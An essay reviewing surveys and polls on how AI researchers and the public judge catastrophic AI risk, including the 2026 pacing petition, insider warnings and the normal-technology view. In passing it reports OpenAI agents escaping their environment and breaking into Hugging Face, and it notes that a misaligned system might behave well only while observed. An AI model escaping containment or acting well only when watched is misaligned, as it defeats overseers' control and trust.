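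In Severin Field's survey of 111 experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but few knew the arguments well. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests explaining the concepts better, which applies the deficit model to experts. But lack of concern could also explain the unfamiliarity, since a researcher who finds the danger far-fetched has little reason to read about it.

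### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Grace's team asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw one of three versions, which concerned:

- future AI advances in general;
- people's inability to control advanced AI;
- AI advances within the next 100 years.

The median answer was 10% for the version about losing control of AI and 5% for the other two. Taken literally, these medians make little sense, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, and one way can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a change of wording was enough to double the median.

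A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents gave 5% or more. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%. When asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33), gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

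The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent estimates. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They answered for two possible futures. In one, progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. In the other, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

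| Who answered | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

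To get one overall figure from the panel's answers, a forecaster has to decide how likely rapid progress is. Ignoring any futures in between, the calculation is:

overall risk = P(rapid) × 10% + P(slow) × 2%

A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 25% chance gets a 4% risk of catastrophe, and one who gives it a 75% chance gets 8%. People may therefore disagree about how dangerous AI is partly because they disagree about how fast it will improve.

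The same experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. They gave a median 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage, compared with 35% among members of the public.

The safety leaders in the last row of the table are the 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security who agreed to share their answers. The summit was a meeting of prominent people in AI safety and the study of threats to humanity's survival. Their mean estimate was 34%, higher than the median because some gave very high figures. People are rarely invited to such a meeting unless they already consider the danger serious, so we can't use the poll to estimate what AI researchers in general believe. Even in this group, the typical person thought humanity would probably survive the century with its freedom.

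### The dispute over the extinction questions

Critics of the 2023 survey object to its question about the probability of human extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complained that asking it promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue that the question treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and gives them no room to describe the risks in their own terms. They add that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, focuses on existential risk.

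Grace defends the survey in *FAQ* (2025). The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people would not have known that extinction would come up. About 95% of those who answered any question continued to the end, so few left in protest. Half of the respondents answered questions on everyday risks such as misinformation before any mention of extinction.

Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who said they had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. People devoted to preventing extinction would not be in this group, so they can't have produced that result. But the finding also weakens the survey as a record of expert judgement, because 5% may be roughly what people say when a disaster seems possible but remote, however much they have thought about it.

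Grace discusses some evidence for this suspicion. Karger and colleagues (2023) gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than those to the ordinary question. Grace replies that researchers have seen the effect only once, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0 or 1, not 5. Her rounding argument is convincing for a typical AI researcher, but it doesn't explain why the form of the question made such a difference.

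Wording also affected the survey's forecasts of progress. The respondents as a group expected an even chance of machines beating people at every task by 2047, but did not expect an even chance of machines being able to do every occupation until 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace accepts that such forecasts are unreliable, and that some respondents probably had in mind terrible outcomes other than everyone dying.

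She makes the more modest claim that the survey shows some people who work in AI worry about extinction. It shows that well, but it can't establish that the risk is 5% rather than 1% or 15%.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by the start of 2026.

### What researchers worry about most

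Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, the UCL team invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take a survey, and analysed responses from 4,260 of them. The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered, and the team sorted the answers by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse through error or ignorance (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk.

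That count is strict. Another 4.0% worried about keeping AI under control or in line with human values, 2.0% about superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% about safety in general and 1.0% about people losing their power to act. A reply could fall into up to three categories, so the five together cover at most 12% of the answers. Even counting all five, about nine in ten researchers were most worried about something else.

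The 3% is a share of people and the 5% from AI Impacts is a probability, so both can be correct, although news reports sometimes treat them as contradictory. Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction and a 90% chance that it will flood the internet with falsehoods. If each names the likelier harm, nobody names extinction. The same researchers, answering honestly, would then produce a figure of 0% in a survey of worries and 5% in a survey of probabilities.

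The UCL team nevertheless presents its result as a correction. In Responsible AI UK's essay *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, members of the team say that asking experts is valuable for learning how they perceive risks now, not for prediction. That is a fair defence of their question, but it also means their result can't show that researchers consider extinction impossible, or even improbable.

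Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of AI researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% saw more risks. In a 2023 survey of the British public, 28% saw more risks. The gap on this claim, defined as it was for evolution, is 9 − 28, or −19 points, which means the public was more pessimistic. The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in 92 countries, but the UCL team found that those in Britain held much the same views as the rest.

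Researchers and the public differ mostly about the benefits of AI. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Both groups chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

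Grace criticises the UCL survey for its low response rate, which she puts at 4%. The UCL team reports 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because UCL counts the 7,595 people who started the survey, while Grace counts only the 4,260 whose answers the team kept. The 15% response rate for her own AI Impacts survey includes everyone who answered at least one question, so it is most comparable to UCL's 7.6%. AI Impacts also paid respondents about $50 each, while UCL paid nothing. Both surveys' response rates are low enough that people who ignored the invitation could differ from those who accepted it.

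The table puts the main results side by side, as shares of researchers.

| What researchers said | Share | Survey | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% | Field, 111 people | About 10% |
| The chance of an outcome as bad as extinction is at least 10% | 38–51% | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 15% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 7.6% |
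| Existential risk is my greatest worry about AI | 3% | O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 7.6% |

The UCL paper appeared in March 2026, but its data are much older. Tech Brew pointed out in April 2025 that the team had finished collecting responses before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, arrived. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, while most of the alarm in 2026 came from companies.

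### Warnings from inside the companies in 2026

Much of that alarm concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which then designs a better one still. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from universities and leading companies. Field writes that researchers at the leading companies worry more about automating their own job, AI research, than about automating any other. He chose people who worked at those companies or had published on the subject, so they were well informed but more likely than most to take the idea seriously.

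Fortune (2026) describes a second worry, misalignment, in which a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that appear only once it has more freedom to act. The two problems make each other worse, because if each generation of AI builds the next faster than people could, people have less time to notice a fault before a more powerful system inherits it.

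*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a joint statement signed by 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will outrun people's capacity to understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down because each company and country is under pressure not to do so alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

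The statement does not mention extinction, but some signatories did in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that people must coordinate to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, so that people in the industry would know that others thought so too.

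Petitions are a poor measure of consensus because they count only the people who agree. Some 31,000 Americans with science degrees signed a petition rejecting human-caused global warming when nearly all climate scientists accepted it. The July signatories also came disproportionately from one company. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir made on 28 July, counts 1,134 names, including 533 (47%) from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. But unlike the climate petition, the July petition had leading scientists in its field behind it. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, who direct the research that they say may need slowing, and most of whom do not specialise in safety.

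The warnings became blunter in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Coxon said the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Several researchers then publicly supported him. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10% or higher and called that "ridiculously high".

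Hubinger's estimate of 10% in a decade is far higher than the 2023 median of 5% in a century. If the risk were the same every year, his estimate would be about 1% a year and the median about 0.05%, some twenty times less. But Hubinger, Turner and Nanda all worked on making AI safe, and in Field's survey safety researchers were already much more worried than their colleagues. The three may have become more willing to speak rather than more afraid.

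Aidan Clark is better evidence that opinion changed, because he is a vice-president of research at OpenAI and had not given such warnings before. Hours before Coxon's resignation, he wrote that "for the first time" he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast, and that he was unsure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes growing alarm across the industry.

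A survey reported in November suggests that the alarm had spread beyond a few companies. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, writes that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. If the sample was representative, most of the field now supports some form of restraint. However, the figure combines researchers who want a modest delay with those who want a halt. A researcher might also support restraint because of cyberattacks or unemployment, without expecting extinction.

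### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect it to change society over decades rather than suddenly. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity as a normal technology.

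Their argument depends on the difference between inventing a technology and using it. A laboratory can produce a more capable model in months, but hospitals, banks and factories need years to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rearrange whole buildings around it. A model that does extremely well in tests therefore has little power over the world until people give it that power.

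The same point supports Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to the fear of misalignment, which is usually that someone will give a powerful system a badly specified goal and it will pursue that goal with disastrous results. They reply that nobody sensible would trust a system with important decisions before it had proved reliable in minor ones, and that a system that misunderstood its instructions so badly would fail early, while the damage was small. They also think that estimates of the chance of extinction are too poorly grounded to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from.

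In November 2026 the two joined Rishi Bommasani, who had proposed NeurIPS as a forum for consensus, to write *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. By then they called AI transformative and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly. They took the automation of AI research seriously, but did not assume that it would lead to superintelligence. They pointed to a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs and code, and its performance on open-ended tasks. Their preferred defence was resilience, or making institutions better able to withstand whatever goes wrong.

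This case is persuasive about hospitals and banks but weaker for the AI companies themselves, which can use a new model in their own research the day they finish it. The July signatories feared this kind of acceleration, and slow adoption elsewhere would do little to restrain it. A misaligned system might also behave well in minor tasks because it was being observed, and its good record would then be weaker evidence than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

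An incident from 2026 gives some support to each side. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped the environment they were supposed to stay in and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People noticed, and OpenAI paused part of its development, much as proponents of the normal-technology view would expect. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, concluded that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act".

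The UCL team's survey does not establish that most researchers share the normal-technology view. The team thinks they do because they worry mainly about how people will use AI, but 51% also agreed that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things a person can, was inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. Researchers who considered it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or control as their main worry, but only 5% of them did.

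### AI researchers and the naturalists of 1870

By 1870 most British scientists had accepted common descent, and those who disagreed about natural selection still agreed that species had evolved. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about catastrophic risk. In surveys from 2023 and 2024, their position looks more like that of the Royal Society in 1864, which honoured Darwin without endorsing his theory.

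By about 1880, almost no working naturalist in North America rejected evolution altogether. Scepticism about AI catastrophe is much more common among AI researchers. The sceptics include Yann LeCun, Narayanan, Kapoor and probably a large share of academic researchers.

Opinion among AI researchers also changed more slowly than it did among naturalists in the 1860s, at least until 2023. In AI Impacts surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance. That estimate stayed the same even though ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys and respondents moved their forecasts of human-level AI thirteen years earlier.

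Naturalists had evidence for evolution that accumulated in one direction, from island species to toothed birds, but AI researchers do not yet agree on what evidence of catastrophic risk would look like. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that "we do not even have clear frameworks" for thinking about where recursive self-improvement would lead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on the risks and remedies, and predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority. It also predicts that beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent. That may happen, but a series of contained incidents could equally convince researchers that the danger is manageable.

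The starting date for any lag between expert and public acceptance depends on the claim. It is probably no later than 2023 for the claim that the risk deserves study. There is no starting date for the claim that a catastrophe is likely, because even the safety leaders' median estimate is below 50%. For the claim that the risk is at least 10%, the date depends on which 2023 survey question is used, because 51% of respondents gave an estimate that high on one question and only 38% did on another.

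## What the public believes about AI risk

Most of the public began to worry about AI without waiting for experts to agree. In January 2023, four months before well-known researchers signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, 55% of Americans said they were worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. By October 2026, nearly two-thirds thought AI was developing too fast. But only about a quarter of American voters think extinction is likely, and far fewer consider AI one of the most important issues. Worry has also begun to divide along political lines, rising among liberals but not among conservatives.

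### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Wording affects polls on AI as much as polls on evolution, so only a repeated question can show a trend. The oldest such question dates from 1987, when the research firm Cambridge Reports asked whether computers with AI would do society more good or more harm. Monmouth University Poll (2023) gives the results of that survey and of two later ones that asked the same question.

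| Effect of AI on society | 1987 | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| Equal amounts of each | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |

The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good hardly changed in 36 years. It was already about four in ten long before researchers began warning the public about extinction, so those warnings cannot have been the source of that view. Public acceptance of common descent, by contrast, depended heavily on what naturalists had found.

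Worry about extinction has changed more. Monmouth asked how worried people were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". YouGov, a polling company that surveys an online panel of volunteers, asks more bluntly how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race". It first asked 20,810 adults this question in April 2023 (YouGov 2023) and repeated it that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024 that seems to have used the same question, and YouGov (2025) adds two more results.

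| Date | Poll | Very worried or concerned | Somewhat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Monmouth University Poll | 16% | 28% | 44% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University Poll | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | YouGov | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | MarketingProfs | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | YouGov | – | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | YouGov | 16% | 27% | 43% |

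The 11-point rise between Monmouth's two polls is larger than their combined margin of error, about 6.5 points. ChatGPT was released two months before the second poll, and 60% of respondents had heard of products like it.

In YouGov's polls, concern fell by about ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, while AI models improved and prominent researchers warned of extinction, and then recovered during 2025. Answers to other repeated poll questions also became more negative that year. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

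When YouGov asked its extinction question again in September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. If moderates fell between the two, about half of all Americans were concerned.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI after the public warnings from AI researchers that September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity.

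Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed results. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that asked about the speed of AI development.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so concerned or not at all |
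| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September | Which is the greater concern | 52% people using AI to harm humanity, 33% autonomous AI agents harming humanity |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September | What US companies should do about powerful AI | 30% stop until its safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune, 8 October | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

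Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned, while YouGov's figure in the same month was about half. The wording probably accounts for most of this difference, because Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end" and is easier to be concerned about. The gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and Monmouth's 55% therefore doesn't show that worry rose by 18 points.

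Only a third of Americans worry more about an AI system escaping human control, which is the classic warning, than about people misusing AI. Those who worry more about misuse have not dismissed AI risk, since a person could use AI to cause a catastrophe.

Support for restraint was broad. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% chose the reverse. These questions mention delay but no personal cost. People might answer differently if told that slower development would mean more expensive medicines or lower pensions.

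### Researchers and the public on the same questions

The best comparison of experts with the public comes from two surveys that Pew Research Center carried out in 2024 and published in April 2025. Pew questioned 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through AI conference programmes. The table also includes Bao, Calice and Brossard's survey of AI scientists. As before, the gap is the experts' share minus the public's.

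| Claim | Experts | Public | Gap in points | More pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years (Pew) | 56% | 17% | +39 | Public |
| I am more concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 15% | 51% | −36 | Public |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew) | 39% | 64% | −25 | Public |
| Government will not go far enough in regulating AI (Pew) | 56% | 58% | −2 | Neither |
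| AI has both high risks and high benefits (Bao and colleagues) | 41% | About 20% | About +20 | Neither |

The first two gaps run in opposite directions, but both mean that the public is more pessimistic about AI than the experts are. The London survey found the same difference between AI researchers and the British public. But American experts and the American public agreed almost exactly that regulation was more likely to be too weak than too strong, so experts' optimism about AI does not make them trust the government to manage it.

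None of these questions concerns extinction, and no survey seems to include the same extinction question for both AI experts and the public, so only rough comparisons are possible. In Field's small survey, 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 73% of the public told Quinnipiac they were concerned. The questions are so different that a gap of about 5 points is too small to mean anything.

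A larger share of the public than of experts almost certainly believes that AI is *likely* to cause human extinction. About 27% of American voters believe this, whereas the median AI researcher in 2023 put the chance at 5% or 10%. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts thought smaller AI disasters were much more likely than the public did.

### Concern and probability

People can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. If every American put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, as the median researcher does, they could all truthfully call extinction unlikely, and many could still truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they were somewhat concerned. The 73% figure therefore does not show that the public considers the danger greater than researchers do.

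Questions about likelihood have a different weakness, because people call many disasters likely. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine. It is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans really expect aliens to wipe out humanity, so some people seem to use "somewhat likely" to mean that they can imagine it happening.

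Another possible distortion is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads. In a May 2023 Reuters poll, 61% of Americans agreed that AI posed risks to humanity and 22% disagreed, according to HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity*. The share who agreed was 15 points higher than the share who told YouGov a month earlier that they were concerned about extinction, though the Reuters statement's milder wording may also explain some of the gap.

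Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, can show up as agreement with opposite statements. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 69.5% of Americans thought using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% thought it would have valuable ones. At least 21% therefore agreed with both (69.5 + 51.7 − 100 = 21.2). This is weak evidence of acquiescence, because a technology can easily have both kinds of outcome. On a pair of statements that do conflict, 45.4% agreed that such uses would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% agreed that they would make it worse. Those shares total only 80%, so people were not simply agreeing with everything. Quinnipiac and YouGov use a scale from very concerned to not at all concerned instead of asking people to agree or disagree.

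Asking people about a risk can make them worry about it for the first time. Monmouth's 2015 poll offers some evidence of this. Among people who had heard nothing at all about recent developments in AI, 47% said they were worried that it might threaten the human race, compared with 44% of those who had heard a lot. The first group must have been reacting to the question itself, or to something other than news about AI.

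Science fiction is the obvious possible source of the public's beliefs about AI risk. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll, brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. But he told Fortune that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Films can make an idea familiar without making it important to people, and an idea from a film can still be true. A person who learned about rogue machines from a film may hold the same belief as a researcher who learned about them from experiments, but will probably hold it less firmly and know less about what might be done.

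College graduates are more likely than other Americans to accept evolution, but in a 2015 Monmouth University poll they were less likely to worry that AI might threaten humanity, at 28% compared with 54% of people with a high school education or less. Someone using the deficit model would have concluded that the worried people were uninformed. By late 2024, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more worried than average, 49% against 36%. Education and self-reported knowledge are different measures, so the pattern may not have reversed, but the later result does not fit the idea that fear of AI comes mostly from ignorance.

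### Priority, votes and use

Few voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction consider it a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both.

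About 7% of the voters who expected extinction (2 in 27) put AI in their top two issues, compared with about 5% of the rest (4 in 73). Rounding makes both estimates uncertain, and the first could be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Still, expecting AI to end the human race seems to have had very little effect on whether a voter considered AI an important issue.

The November 2026 midterm elections also suggest that AI is a low priority for most voters. About four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

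AI did affect the 2026 campaign through data centres, the large buildings of computers that run it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Large majorities opposed building one in their community. Voters can object to a data centre because of electricity bills, noise or the loss of farmland, so this opposition is little evidence that they fear extinction. It does suggest that AI becomes a voting issue more easily when its effects are local and visible.

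Five weeks before the election, 71% of voters also preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). That preference would not necessarily decide their votes. When the poll asked which party would handle seven issues better, 16% had no opinion on AI, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the others. Many voters had evidently not yet connected AI with their choice between the parties.

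The share of Americans who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). About one in four adults now uses a chatbot every day, yet more Americans expect AI to have a negative effect on society than a positive one, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

People can use AI and still be worried about it, because one person who gives up a chatbot does nothing to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, just as one driver who gives up a car does almost nothing for the climate. The most frequent users were also the most worried in YouGov's 2023 poll. Of the people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This may be because regular users have a better sense of what the technology can do. Younger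 people and those who follow technology closely may also be more likely both to use AI and to have heard the arguments about extinction.

### Acceptance or assent

These results support two different descriptions of public opinion. In the first, the public has already accepted the warning. A majority worried about the threat by January 2023, and most people agreed soon afterwards that AI posed risks to humanity. By autumn 2026, three-quarters wanted companies to slow down or stop. Most AI researchers agreed by 2023 at the latest that the risk deserved study, so the lag between the two groups on that claim is about zero, and it is unclear which reached a majority first. The result also depends on wording, since on YouGov's blunter question the public had no majority in 2023 and may only just have reached one in 2026.

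In the second description, people agree with the warning when a pollster mentions it and then think about other things. Climate change offers a precedent. In 2021 the psychologist Caroline Hickman and her colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56% agreed that humanity was doomed. Green parties have won a far smaller share of the vote. Some respondents may have been expressing how bad they felt rather than making a forecast.

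The second description fits the evidence better, particularly Jain's finding that voters who expect extinction give AI hardly more or less importance than other voters do. But low priority does not prove that the belief is insincere. Some people may think there is nothing useful they can do. Theusch, for example, said he had no way to control AI. Others may think the danger is decades away and have more immediate concerns, such as next week's rent. Most of the researchers in the London survey did not put extinction first either.

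Jain expects opinion to stay theoretical until AI affects people's own lives, and then to change quickly. He compares this to abortion, where polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States, would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. He also points out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. The comparison with abortion is plausible for jobs but less reassuring for extinction, because the event that would make the danger real to everyone might come too late for public opinion to matter.

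### What changes people's minds

The warnings of September 2026 were a natural test of whether experts can move the public, and the results are mixed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives and 34% said it would do more good, little changed from March. The share who think AI is moving too fast doesn't seem to have jumped either. It was 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 71% in an early May poll that YouGov (2026) cites, and 64% in an October AP-NORC poll. These three polls used different wording, so they can rule out only a large change.

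By contrast, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in the United States and Britain soon after the warnings. The warnings may have made people more worried about the risks of AI in general without changing what they expected in their own lives. But concern had been rising since early 2025, so the warnings may not have caused any increase in those weeks.

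In an experiment, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) assigned about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read different news headlines about AI. Those who read a few headlines about catastrophic risks became more concerned about catastrophe, at least for a while. They did not become less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, as critics of the extinction warnings had feared they would. Participants remained more worried about those harms than about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether the effect lasts for months or changes how people vote.

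Opinion also changed during 2025, and no single warning explains the change. More people were using AI at work and at home, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. General dislike of AI may be raising concern about all its risks, including extinction. If so, researchers' estimates of the danger may affect public opinion less than rumours of redundancies do.

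### Differences between countries

The polls described so far are mostly American, and Americans are not typical of people worldwide. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2026 and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. The pattern was similar in 2023, when about two-thirds of people in Britain and Australia told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous, compared with about a quarter in Japan.

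A country's acceptance of evolution seems to be a poor guide to its response to warnings about AI. Japan accepted human evolution much more readily than the United States did, and is among the countries least nervous about AI. Britain also accepted evolution readily, but is among the most nervous. This ranking is limited evidence, because nervousness about AI products is very different from belief in a catastrophe, and people in different cultures use answer scales differently.

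### The start of a political division

For several years, worry about AI was almost unrelated to politics. In 2023, conservatives were very slightly more concerned than liberals that AI would end humanity. A Clearer Thinking study using American data from October 2025 found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Together, the background factors the researchers measured explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

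That changed in 2026. The table gives the results in order. The first and fourth rows, from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, use the same measure, so they can show a trend. The other rows compare Democrats with Republicans on different questions, including one from a YouGov poll that asked about "a technology" ending the human race without naming AI.

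| Date | Claim | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| Early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | +5 |
| September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% | +17 |
| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
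| October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About +25 |

On the repeated question, the difference between liberals and conservatives shifted by 20 points in about three years. Even if the 2026 poll had only 300 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a 17-point difference. The division over the speed of AI may have opened even faster. The share of Republicans who thought AI was advancing too quickly fell from two-thirds in early summer to about half by October, although different pollsters asked the question.

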